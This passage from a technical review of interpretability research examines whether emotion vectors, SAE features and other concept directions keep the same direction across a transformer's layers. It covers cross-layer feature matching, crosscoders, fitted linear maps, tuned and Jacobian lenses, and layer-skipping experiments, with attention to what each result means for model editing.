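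For model editing, the shared neighbours may be more useful than the overall score. An emotion edited in the first 22 layers would have about seven of the ten nearest neighbours it has at layer 31. Close synonyms would be hard to separate at any depth. At layer 31, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987, so ablating "afraid" leaves only 16% of the length of "scared".

### Do the directions themselves persist?

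Hollowell's data contain indirect evidence that the directions of the emotion vectors change between layers. He measured how strongly each vector promotes its own emotion word when passed through the model's final normalisation and output matrix. At layer 22 the median emotion word ranked about 23,700th among 256,000 tokens, and at layer 23 about 5,400th. The normalisation removes any difference in length, so two vectors with the same direction would produce the same ranking. The directions must therefore have changed between these layers, although we can't tell from the ranks by how much. The change may be specific to the larger models. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions, the median emotion word was among the top 10,000 from the first layer, even though the relations between emotions were almost the same.

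Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, measured both kinds of alignment. They built vectors for the same 171 emotions in two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In the Gemma model, CKA between the emotion vectors was at least 0.73 for any two layers, but the cosine between valence directions estimated at neighbouring layers reached only about 0.55. They conclude that similar representations at two layers don't guarantee a shared valence direction.

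The conclusion is sound, but the cosines probably exaggerate the change. Van der Ben and colleagues had only nine stories per emotion, and they used the first principal component as the valence direction wherever it correlated significantly with human ratings. Between layers 16 and 17 of the Gemma model, that correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.14 on one set of stories. Valence may have moved to a later component because something else began to vary more. The estimated direction would then change sharply even if every emotion vector had barely changed. Comparing each emotion's own vector between layers would avoid this problem.

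The high CKA is also questionable. In Apertus-8B, the first component's correlation with valence was 0.089 or 0.090 at every layer from 2 to 8. Such a constant value suggests that a few very large coordinates, unrelated to emotion, determined the first component. These coordinates would also push CKA towards 1.

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built emotion vectors that would suit a direct comparison between layers. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B to respond to everyday events with one of six emotions, and recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. To cancel the content of each event, they subtracted its mean activation over the six emotions. In plots of the activations, clusters began to form at layer 9 and kept a stable arrangement from layer 12 onward, with anger near disgust and sadness near fear. This stable arrangement is again evidence about the relations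 between emotions, not about their directions.

Wang and colleagues also steered the model by adding the vectors at layers 11–20, and 91% of its responses to new events expressed the intended emotion. But each layer received its own vector, as in the risk-taking experiments, so the result doesn't show whether one layer's vector would have worked at other layers.

### What "stable across depth" means in Reichman and colleagues

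Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, describe a low-dimensional emotional subspace in Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, and call its structure stable across layers. They used a synthetic dataset in which the same neutral sentences were rewritten to express different emotions. They averaged the activations over each sentence and applied a singular value decomposition at each layer.

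The evidence for stability is that the emotions keep a similar order along the leading components from layer to layer. Reichman and colleagues ranked the emotions by their position on each component at each layer, then correlated the rankings between layers. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average Spearman correlations were 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80 for the first three components. Across all the models, they ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. Before ranking, the researchers flipped the sign of a component where necessary to make the layers agree. With these flips, random rankings of nine emotions would have an average correlation of about 0.3, so the results are well above chance.

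This is again a relational result, because each ranking uses that layer's own component, and rotating the component together with all the emotions leaves the ranking unchanged. Reichman and colleagues acknowledge that the orientation of the components may shift, but their conclusion that emotional representations are "directionally consistent across layers" goes further than the rankings support.

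The paper also reports cosines of 0.83–0.94 between an emotion's mean vector in the synthetic sentences and its mean vector in human-written texts. These are computed within each layer and then averaged over layers, so they show that the direction carries over from one dataset to the other, but not whether it carries over from one layer to the next.

### When the content of a concept changes

Sofroniew and colleagues also examined which texts activate emotion vectors at different layers. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. The early layers show no clear difference in emotion at the digit that differs between the two prompts. In later layers, activation along the "terrified" vector is higher for the dangerous dose, and the difference is largest just before the assistant's reply.

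Negation follows a similar pattern. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion both activate that emotion's vector at the emotion word. By the late layers, the activation for "not feeling" has dropped to almost zero.

In a third test, a user says that their marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the early layers, the two versions differ mainly at the word "good" or "hard", while in the late layers the difference continues into the description of the party. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers encode the local emotional tone of words, and that later layers combine it with context to represent the emotion relevant to the coming text.

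None of this necessarily lowers the score in their cross-layer test, because the vectors are averages over whole stories. In a story about fear, the words are fearful and fear is also the relevant emotion. So a layer that encodes only the tone of words can produce nearly the same table as one that encodes the emotion in context.

"Terrified" has the same label at early and late layers because the same stories define it at every layer. Its relations to other emotions are also much the same, but different texts activate it, so it may not be the same concept at both. This difference could arise in at least two ways, which have different consequences for editing.

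The model might use the same direction at every layer and revise the activation along it as later layers incorporate context. At an early layer, "not afraid" would activate the fear direction because the model hasn't yet combined the two words, and a later layer would cancel that activation. An editor could then use the same direction at every layer, but an early ablation might not last, since later layers could write the emotion again from context.

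Alternatively, the word's tone might stay in the residual stream along its original direction while later layers write the relevant emotion along another, in which case one name would cover two concepts. Ablating the early direction would then impair the model's interpretation of emotional words, including the "afraid" in "not afraid", but might have little effect on the emotion that shapes its reply.

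To tell these cases apart, one could measure late-layer activations along an early layer's fear vector for sentences such as "I am not afraid". If the activation falls to zero, as it does along the late layer's own vector, the first account is more likely. If it stays high, the early content is still present alongside the later content. The test should use sentences whose wording and relevant emotion differ in tone, because the two almost always match in the original stories.

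## Sparse autoencoder features matched from layer to layer

In the studies so far, researchers picked a concept such as fear and estimated its direction at every layer. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead find thousands of directions in a layer's activations without labels, and researchers then work out what each direction responds to. This lets researchers compare layers over far more concepts, but they now also have to decide which feature at one layer, if any, is "the same" as a given feature at another.

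### Why features need matching

An SAE takes an activation x, computes a long list of numbers z that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to bring x̂ close to x, while the function σ or a penalty keeps most of z at zero. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and a typical SAE for it has 16,384 entries in z, with about 70 active at a time. Each entry is a feature. Its row of W determines when it is active, and its column of D, the decoder vector, is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction.

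Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and the order of its features is arbitrary, so feature 500 at layer 5 has no connection with feature 500 at layer 6. Dictionaries from two layers may also divide the same content differently, so a feature in one may have no single correct match in the other. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer-5 feature in GPT-2 Small that responds to "special" in several contexts and a related layer-7 feature that responds mainly to "Special" in a law-enforcement job title.

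### Matching by activity

Balcells and colleagues matched features by correlating their activations. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and compared each feature with every feature in the next layer, about six billion pairs. They counted a feature as passed on if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose that threshold by reading descriptions of feature pairs and judging which pairs meant the same thing.

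By this standard, more than half of the features disappear at each layer and a similar share appear, rising to 80% in the later layers. Some features last much longer. One that responds to the word "panic" has a counterpart at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96–0.99 between neighbouring layers. Some new features look like combinations of old ones. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer-1 features are also active, one for Baltic countries and one for place names, especially in Estonia.

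The correlation between two features' activations doesn't depend on the features' directions. If a layer rotated every concept by 90°, the matched features would still be active on the same tokens. Matching by correlation can therefore show that two layers detect the same thing, but not that they represent it in the same direction.

A missing counterpart is also hard to interpret, because the feature may still be in the residual stream but missing from the next layer's dictionary. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of the features there and suggest that the features no longer exist, possibly because they split or merged.

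That check can miss some surviving features. If the next SAE reconstructs an old direction from several of its own features, the direction won't appear in the reconstruction error, even though it may still be fully present in the residual stream. Projecting the next layer's full activations onto the old direction would be a more direct test.

### Matching by direction

Decoder vectors at different layers have the same number of coordinates, so we can also match features by cosine similarity. The simplest rule pairs each feature with the feature at the other layer whose decoder vector is most similar, which tests same-coordinates alignment. Balcells and colleagues tried this briefly and dropped it after unpromising results, partly because they thought how the residual stream is organised might change between layers.

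The simple rule allows many features to share one partner. SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced, instead looks for the best one-to-one pairing. For decoder vectors aᵢ at one layer and bⱼ at the other, it finds the permutation π that minimises

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − b_π(i)‖²

Every permutation uses each vector exactly once, so the squared lengths always add up to the same total. Minimising the sum of squared distances is therefore the same as maximising Σᵢ aᵢ · b_π(i), a standard assignment problem with efficient solvers.

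Before matching, Balagansky and colleagues rescale the features. In the SAEs they used, a feature stays at zero until its input exceeds a learned threshold θ, and these thresholds grow with depth, as does the norm of the residual stream. They divide each feature's encoder weights by θ and multiply its decoder vector by θ. This doesn't change the SAE's output, but it gives features with high thresholds more influence on the matching. The rescaling improved the matches, as judged by a language model that compared written descriptions of the paired features.

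The language model labelled almost no pairs in Gemma-2-2B's early layers as having the same meaning, but the number began to rise after layer 10. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. Chaining pairings between neighbouring layers worked over short distances but became less accurate over longer ones.

Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They computed the features at layer t, replaced each with its match at layer t+1, and rebuilt the activation with the later dictionary. From layer 10 onward, the model lost little accuracy. But it did just as well in late layers, and better in early ones, when they rebuilt the activation with layer t's own dictionary and passed that on. The small loss is therefore mainly evidence that one layer changes the residual stream very little, not that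 the matches are correct.

### Tracing a feature through one layer

Within a layer, a new feature in the stream can only come from the attention step or the feed-forward network. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) extends the matching to those sources. The researchers take a feature from the stream after a layer and find its highest cosine with the features of three other SAEs, one each for the stream before the layer, the attention output and the feed-forward output.

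If a feature's only close match is in the earlier residual stream, it probably passed through the layer unchanged. If its only close match is in the attention or feed-forward output, the layer probably created it. Close matches in both the stream and a sublayer suggest that the layer modified an existing feature. Some features have no close match in any of these places. Laptev and colleagues repeat the search backwards through the model to build what they call a flow graph.

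They checked these labels in Gemma-2-2B by recording which of a feature's predecessors were active on the same token. Up to about layer 5, many features had no active predecessor. From layer 16 onward, a growing share of features came from the residual stream alone, and after layer 18 the feed-forward networks seemed to create fewer new features.

They also removed a predecessor's contribution from the activations and measured whether the later feature turned off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. For features carried by the stream, some of this effect would be expected from the geometry alone. If two decoder vectors are nearly parallel, removing one from the stream also removes most of the other, unless the layer writes it again.

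### How much whole dictionaries overlap

We can also compare two dictionaries without pairing their features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the 50 principal directions of each layer's decoder vectors and computed the mean cosine of the principal angles between neighbouring layers. They also counted the features whose best match in the next layer had a cosine below 0.3.

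| Layers | GPT-2 Small: overlap | GPT-2 Small: features without a match | Gemma-2-2B: overlap | Gemma-2-2B: features without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 86.8% | 0.23 | 82.8% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.95 | 16.0% | 0.36 | 51.9% |
| Later | 0.92–0.96 | 30–40% | 0.34–0.51 | Under 5% |
| Random subspaces | About 0.22 | – | About 0.12 | – |

The last row gives the chance level for 50-dimensional subspaces in streams of 768 and 2,304 dimensions. At the first transition, the overlap is barely above chance in GPT-2 but almost twice chance in Gemma, although the raw values look similar. Gemma's later layers clearly share directions, with overlap at about three to four times chance, even though it is far below GPT-2's.

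GPT-2's first transition is probably abrupt because these SAEs use the stream as it enters each layer, so "layer 0" is the input vectors, before any attention. Cho and colleagues likewise attribute the shift to the change from token identity to contextual information. Balcells and colleagues used the same SAEs and found pairs across this transition that were active on nearly the same tokens, including the "panic" pair, with a correlation of 0.97. Some features may therefore keep their meaning while their direction changes, but testing this would require comparing both activations and directions for the same pairs.

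Dictionaries from two layers can overlap highly even if individual concepts change direction. Suppose layer 5 has two features at 0° and 90° in a plane, and layer 6 has two at 45° and 135° in the same plane. The overlap is perfect, but no feature has a cosine above 0.71 with any feature in the other layer. The top 50 directions also leave out most of the stream, and a particular concept may lie mainly in the rest.

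Low overlap doesn't show that features have moved, either. If decoder vectors are spread almost evenly over the stream, many directions have nearly the same variance, so small changes can alter which 50 have the most. This may be why GPT-2 has much higher overlap than Gemma in the later layers, even though a far larger share of its features have no match.

Even the matched features are only loosely aligned. A cosine threshold of 0.3 rules out chance matches, since the best of 24,576 random directions in GPT-2's residual stream would have a cosine of about 0.15 with a given feature. But if two features have a cosine of 0.3, ablating the direction of one leaves 95% of the other's length.

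### Which features persist

Cho and colleagues mainly studied single-token features, which respond almost entirely to one word and its variants, because their meaning is easy to verify. Such features are rare. GPT-2 Small has 364 by the definition they use for most of the paper, and 331 of those are at layer 0.

These features persist better than others. From layer 0 to layer 1, their similarity to the closest next-layer feature was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for the rest. One reason may be that their decoder vectors are close to the model's input vectors, which the residual stream carries forward. Their average cosine with the input vector of their word was 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other features.

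Feature pairs that matched more strongly across layers also had more similar meanings. For pairs that scored more than 50 standard deviations above chance, the similarity between their written descriptions averaged 0.68, compared with 0.16 for pairs that scored below 5. For Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 0.61 and 0.32. One can't convert the standard-deviation scores into angles by using random directions as the baseline, because in 768 dimensions even two identical vectors would be only 28 standard deviations above chance.

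The most persistent pairs were mostly names, such as "Cruz" and "Matt". Descriptions of single-token features usually contain the word itself, so two descriptions of the same feature are easy to recognise as similar. This is good evidence that some single-word features keep both their direction and meaning across layers, but it has little bearing on a concept like deception, which no single word identifies.

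### A counterexample from cell biology

Features don't always persist through a transformer's residual stream. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2–3% of features had a decoder vector that matched one at the adjacent layer. Of the 4,608 features at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 67 at layer 4 and 10 at layer 8, and none had a match past layer 11.

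Of the few layer-0 features that lasted four layers or more, 3.7% were associated with known biological processes or interactions, compared with 59.6% of the short-lived ones. This is the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2, where the most persistent features had the clearest shared meaning.

Features at distant layers were nevertheless active together. Kendiukhov compared layers 0 and 5, 5 and 11, and 11 and 17, and found that 97.4–99.8% of features had at least one strong partner. Strong partners are active together more than eight times as often as they would be if they were independent. Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds biological content at every layer instead of preserving it in fixed directions.

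That conclusion is plausible, but the 97–99.8% is weaker support than it seems. To be counted, a feature needs only one strong partner among thousands of candidates, and the partner needn't have the same meaning. One of the strongest links connects a feature for regulating the protein complex mTORC1 with one for autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own components. These concepts are biologically related but different, so an editor couldn't assume that removing the first feature would remove the second.

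### One dictionary for several layers

Training a single dictionary on several layers avoids matching altogether. The best-known version is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced in a preliminary note. A crosscoder combines the activations x₁, …, x_L of one token at L layers into a single list z, then rebuilds every layer from it:

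z = σ(W₁x₁ + … + W_L x_L + b), x̂ₗ = Dₗz + cₗ

Each feature has one activation but a separate decoder vector for every layer, so it can represent a concept whose direction changes with depth. The cosines between its decoder vectors would measure that change.

Crosscoders seem to work less well than this suggests. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained them on eight middle layers of four small models. They counted the layers a feature uses by dividing its total dependence on all the layers by its largest dependence on any one layer. When they measured dependence by the lengths of the decoder vectors, the average feature used more than seven of the eight layers. When they instead set each layer's input to zero and measured how much the feature's activation changed, it used only about two.

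The gap arises because the training objective measures each layer's reconstruction error separately and doesn't require a feature to draw on several layers. If activations at different layers are correlated, a feature computed from layer 10 alone can help reconstruct layer 3. The concept may still be present in the other layers, because the crosscoder may be using the layer where it is easiest to detect.

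Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder design so that features share patterns across layers, and hid random layers during training. The number of layers a feature uses roughly doubled, reconstruction error fell by 25–50%, and a language model rated 3–13 times as many features as coherent. Hiding layers penalises dependence on a single layer, so it directly caused part of the doubling. The lower error is better evidence that the layers share structure that ordinary crosscoders miss.

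A multi-layer SAE makes the stronger assumption that each feature has the same decoder vector at every layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one ordinary SAE on the activations from all layers, treating each layer's activations as separate examples. If concepts kept their directions across layers, a feature should become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

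On a given token, however, a feature was often active at only one layer, and which layer that was varied across tokens. The variance in the layer at which a feature was active was about a hundred times as large over many tokens as on a single token. A direction can therefore be useful throughout a model without staying active from one layer to the next on a given token.

A feature can stop being active at a later layer even if its component is still in the residual stream. Lawson and colleagues standardise the activations, and the SAE then keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, usually 32. As later layers add material to the stream, an unchanged component becomes a smaller part of the total and can fall below the cutoff. Measuring the stream's component along the feature's decoder vector would show whether it has disappeared or only shrunk relative to the rest.

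Lawson and colleagues also passed each layer through a map that brings it closer to the final layer's coordinates. The results stayed qualitatively similar, so a simple change of coordinates doesn't seem to explain the short activations. But the map was originally designed to predict the model's output, and one fitted to concepts might align the layers better.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents RouteSAE, in which a small router picks one layer for each token and passes that layer's activation to a shared SAE. RouteSAE needs far fewer parameters than a crosscoder, which has a separate encoder and decoder for every layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, it found 22.5% more interpretable features than standard SAEs at the same sparsity. But because it uses one layer per token, it can't show whether a feature is present at two layers at once,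 and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet optimised for finding cross-layer features.

### How much depends on the SAEs

All these methods compare dictionaries, which depend on training choices as well as on the model. Cho and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starting points match only partly, a low match rate between layers may not reflect any change in the model.

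The proper noise floor is therefore the match rate between two such SAEs at one layer. Neither SAE Match nor Balcells and colleagues' study includes this control. It matters most for Kendiukhov's 2–3% match rate. If two SAEs for one Geneformer layer also matched at 3%, Kendiukhov's figure would have nothing to do with depth, whereas if they matched at 60%, it would be strong evidence of change between layers.

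Training could also create false matches. If the SAEs for all the layers start from the same random weights, features that barely move during training will look alike across layers. This is unlikely to explain the matches in Gemma-2-2B, because Balagansky and colleagues also paired features by their position in the dictionary, and those pairs fit poorly.

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the failure of matching in early layers mainly to uneven sparsity. In the SAEs they used, the average number of active features varied between 59 and 141 over layers 0–4, and choosing SAEs with more similar sparsity improved the reconstruction of the next layer from matched features. However, the SAEs for layers 5–9 had 68–73 active features, close to the 71–83 at most later layers, and the language model still rated few pairs there as having the same meaning. Vague descriptions of early features could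 be another cause, as could a real change in the representations.

Dictionary size affects matching because larger dictionaries can divide concepts more finely. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found 158 single-token features in a dictionary of about 16,000 and 654 in one of about 65,000. Suppose one layer's dictionary has a single feature for a concept, and the next layer's has two perpendicular features that sum to the same direction. Each of the two has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. A one-to-one pairing matches one of them to the original and the other to an unrelated feature, even though the concept's direction is the same in both layers.

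### Ablation and steering with the features

The choice of SAE also affects the effect of deleting a feature. Cho and colleagues subtracted single-token features from the residual stream, one at a time, across the full depth of five models. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, this lowered the model's score for the corresponding word significantly more than deleting comparable features did. Late deletions reduced that score 13–30 times as much as early ones, while early deletions caused 4–16 times as much total disruption in later layers. Two features with the same direction at different depths may therefore have quite different effects.

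The effects also varied with the type of SAE. Deletions had a detectable effect on some later layer at 92–100% of layers in the Gemma models, but at only 31–34% with the LlamaScope SAEs. LlamaScope covers only Llama-based models here, so the difference could come from the models. More informative comparisons within the Gemma models showed that features for the same word had larger effects in one family of SAEs than in another, and that changing only the activation function shifted the effects in the opposite direction. Cho and colleagues therefore advise repeating causal tests whenever switching to a different family of SAEs.

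Laptev and colleagues made the most direct use of matched features for editing. They chose ten physics features at layers from 3 to 24 of Gemma-2-2B and used flow graphs to find related features at other layers. They tried to stop the model from writing about science after a prompt about problems in theoretical physics. Each intervention's score was its success at removing the topic multiplied by the coherence of the text.

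Suppressing the larger set over several layers worked better than suppressing the original ten, and the result depended less on the strength of the intervention. Laptev and colleagues suggest that many small changes disturb the stream less than one large change. When they promoted a topic instead, intervening on several layers made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from correct matching, because the larger set removes more from the stream in total and the researchers kept only features whose descriptions remained relevant to the topic. A fairer comparison would use the same number of relevant features, chosen without the flow graph, at the same total strength.

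RouteSAE has been tested less thoroughly for steering, and only two examples have been published. Raising a feature for the Olympics made the model talk about the Olympics whatever the question, and raising one for "doing everything possible" made its answers more determined. These examples show that features from a shared dictionary can control the output, but not that the same feature would work equally well at every layer.

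## Linear maps that carry one layer's representations into another's

When a concept's direction changes between two layers, an editor could still reuse the earlier direction with a reliable way to convert it. The simplest conversion is a matrix that maps one layer's vectors to the other's. Researchers either fit this matrix to recorded activations or calculate it from the layers in between, and the two methods can give different directions for the same concept.

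### Fitting a map to activations

Run a model on many texts and record each token's vector xᵢ at layer 5 and yᵢ at layer 20, then subtract each layer's mean. The least-squares map is the matrix A that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Axᵢ − yᵢ‖², which gives A = Cov(y, x) Cov(x)⁻¹

The least-squares map A can rotate, stretch and skew the space, or flatten some dimensions entirely. The orthogonal (Procrustes) map R minimises the same sum of squared errors using only rotations and reflections. If the rows of X and Y are the two layers' vectors, and YᵀX has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

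*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three requirements for the orthogonal map: equal dimensions, known pairs, and preserved distances. Within one model, the first two are met because all layers have the same width and each token supplies a pair, but distances may change between layers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses a fitted rotation to remove changes of coordinates between layers and isolate the nonlinear steps of the model's reasoning. But what remains after the rotation also includes any stretching, which is linear.

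A difference in means m at layer 5 becomes Am at layer 20 if the map A is accurate. A probe's weights w must instead become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores as before. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that the two rules preserve the same angles only if the map is a rotation, up to overall scale. Moving a probe with A can therefore fail even if A is perfect.

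Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted least-squares maps between all pairs of layers in GPT-2 and BERT, using 9,000 sentences for fitting and 3,000 for testing. The maps predicted later layers' vectors better than the unchanged earlier vectors did, and in BERT the unchanged vectors failed as predictions between most layers. In GPT-2, the researchers also mapped each layer's vectors to the last layer and decoded them into words. Up to layer 44 of 48, mapping raised the rate at which the top word matched the full model's by over 20 percentage points. These gains don't measure rotation alone, since an unchanged vector also fits badly if the residual stream only grows or shifts.

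A linear map can predict most of another layer's representation and still lose a concept. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) passes the map through a bottleneck 1% as wide as the residual stream. In the 1,600-dimensional GPT-2 that Yom Din and colleagues used, the bottleneck would have 16 dimensions, and the map would lose any concept outside them.

### Following a small change through the layers

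The second method starts from the update rule h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)). If we add a small vector δ to h(l), the next layer's vector changes by about Jδ, where

J = I + ∂F/∂h

is the layer's Jacobian. The identity matrix I comes from the residual stream, which carries δ forward unchanged, and ∂F/∂h is the layer's response to δ. For several layers, one multiplies their Jacobians.

To see how J can change a direction, suppose a neuron reads the stream along a unit vector r, responds with slope g, and writes along w. It adds g·wrᵀ to J. If w = −r, the neuron scales a small change along r by 1 − g. In *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) found neurons in GPT-2 and GPT-J that in this way erase the direction they read, and others that preserve it.

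A two-dimensional example shows why following a direction with J can give a different answer from estimating it again. Suppose that texts with and without a concept differ by (1, 0) on average at one layer. The next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, so J carries (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), a turn of 27°. In texts with the concept, the layer's attention step also finds evidence of it at other positions and adds (0, 1.5). The difference in means at the later layer is therefore

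(1, 0.5) + (0, 1.5) = (1, 2)

The cosine between the carried direction and this new estimate is 0.80. Ablating the carried direction at the later layer leaves 60% of the length of the concept difference, while ablating the original direction there leaves 89%. Ablating the concept at the earlier layer would leave the (0, 1.5) from attention, or 67% of the length. The Jacobian correctly maps the old component to the later layer, but the later layer has partly computed the concept anew.

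Thresholds can have a similar effect. If a neuron is inactive for most texts, a small change won't activate it, so J will show no response. The full difference between texts with and without the concept may still be large enough to activate it.

A least-squares map would give a different result in this example. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The fitted map then sends (1, 0) to (1, 2), because its coefficients for the first coordinate include attention's contribution. This is the right direction for ablating the concept at the later layer but the wrong prediction for steering, since adding (1, 0) at the earlier layer would change the later layer's representation by only (1, 0.5).

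Even when a map carries a direction accurately, an edit can have different side effects at the two layers. Suppose a second concept lies along (0, 1) at both layers. Ablating (1, 0) at the earlier layer doesn't directly change it, but ablating (1, 0.5) at the later layer shortens it to 89% of its length, because the map, unlike a rotation, didn't keep the two concepts perpendicular.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

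Researchers first used maps between layers to read a model's intermediate predictions. The logit lens, introduced by nostalgebraist in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate vector, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it is unreliable on several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often just the input token.

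Belrose and colleagues find that the later layers' additions have a nonzero average and that the coordinates drift with depth. Their tuned lens corrects for both by replacing a layer's representation h with Ah + b before decoding, with a separate A and b for each layer. They train A and b so that the decoded predictions match the model's final ones.

To measure the drift, they computed the covariance matrix of the activations at each layer of Pythia 12B, flattened each matrix into a vector, and took the cosine between pairs of layers. Two very large dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the result. With those removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers grew further apart. However, this measures only indirectly whether concepts rotate, because if activations varied equally in all directions, every concept could rotate without changing the covariance.

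They also applied each layer's map at other layers and measured how much the prediction loss rose. The increase was small for nearby layers and tended to be larger where the covariances were less similar (Spearman correlation −0.78). Moving a map from a layer with the very large dimensions to one without them raised the loss more than the reverse.

These results suggest that neighbouring layers share much of what matters for the next token, but part of a map's success may come from b, which is the same for every input. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tuned lens's A was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from b. There, the tuned lens had learned which words are generally likely and hardly translated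 the activations. If the same is true of Pythia's early layers, a map could transfer well between them without showing that they share concept directions.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replace the trained map with the Jacobian from each layer to the last, averaged over a thousand prompts and over current and later token positions. Multiplying a word's output direction by the transpose of this matrix gives the direction at the earlier layer that most promotes the word.

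The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token and the Jacobian lens was the worst, but the Jacobian lens was better at finding intermediate steps. In one example, where the model had to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. On such multi-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating those of the other lenses. Like the least-squares map in the example above, the tuned lens probably predicts what usually comes later instead of what the current component causes.

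Gurnee and colleagues also compared the Jacobian lens's direction for a word, which promotes that word, with the logit lens's, which is the word's output direction. The average cosine between the two was near zero in the first third of the model, rose to about 0.7 by 58% of its depth, and approached 1 in the last few layers. A cosine of 0.7 means that about half of the Jacobian direction's squared length lies along the output direction.

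The low early cosines may partly reflect the method. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant, the R-Lens, which limits the build-up of calculation errors and gives cleaner readings of early layers. Averaging Jacobians across contexts also distorts the result, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Suppose a layer carries (1, 0) to (1, 1) in half of all contexts and to (1, −1) in the rest. The average Jacobian leaves it at (1, 0), although the direction turns by 45° in every context. In four open models, the singular values of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians. The lens therefore favours directions that the model transforms similarly in many contexts.

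Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the average Jacobian equals the least-squares map if activations follow a Gaussian distribution. The proof treats the later vector as a function of the earlier vector at one position, so it leaves out related information that attention brings from other positions. That information makes the two maps differ in the two-dimensional example. In Qwen3-8B, the estimated errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian activations both shrank as the starting layer approached the last.

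### How linear is one layer?

For neighbouring layers, a linear map can look almost perfect for an uninteresting reason. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), a tool for studying models that handle both text and images, scores linearity as

1 − min over A of ‖TᵢA − Tᵢ₊₁‖²

where Tᵢ holds one layer's activations, scaled to a total length of 1. The next layer's vectors contain this layer's vectors, so the score is bound to be high whenever a layer adds little. If it adds something completely unpredictable that is a tenth as long as the stream, the score is still 0.99. The tool also has a version that excludes the residual and is therefore a better test of the layer's own computation.

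### Skipping and reordering layers

Skipping a layer is equivalent to replacing it with the identity map. The next layer then receives the skipped layer's input, and it can work normally only if that vector already contains most of the information it uses, in the usual coordinates.

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021), skipping one layer often had little effect on performance unless it was the first. Skipping more layers in a row did more damage, but how much depended on the task. Skipping more than two consecutive middle layers badly hurt performance on two tests of logical inference between sentences, whereas sentiment classification held up until three or four were skipped.

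*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Removing the first layer or swapping it with the second ruined the predictions, but the same changes to middle layers had a much smaller effect. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than removing one. The swap result is better evidence for shared coordinates than the removal result, because a layer that read and wrote in the wrong coordinates should do more harm than a missing one.

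*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) concludes from similar experiments that the middle layers share one representation space, with separate spaces for the first and last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared layers by the similarities among their word directions and found a similar division into an early block covering about a third of the model, a long middle block and a short late block.

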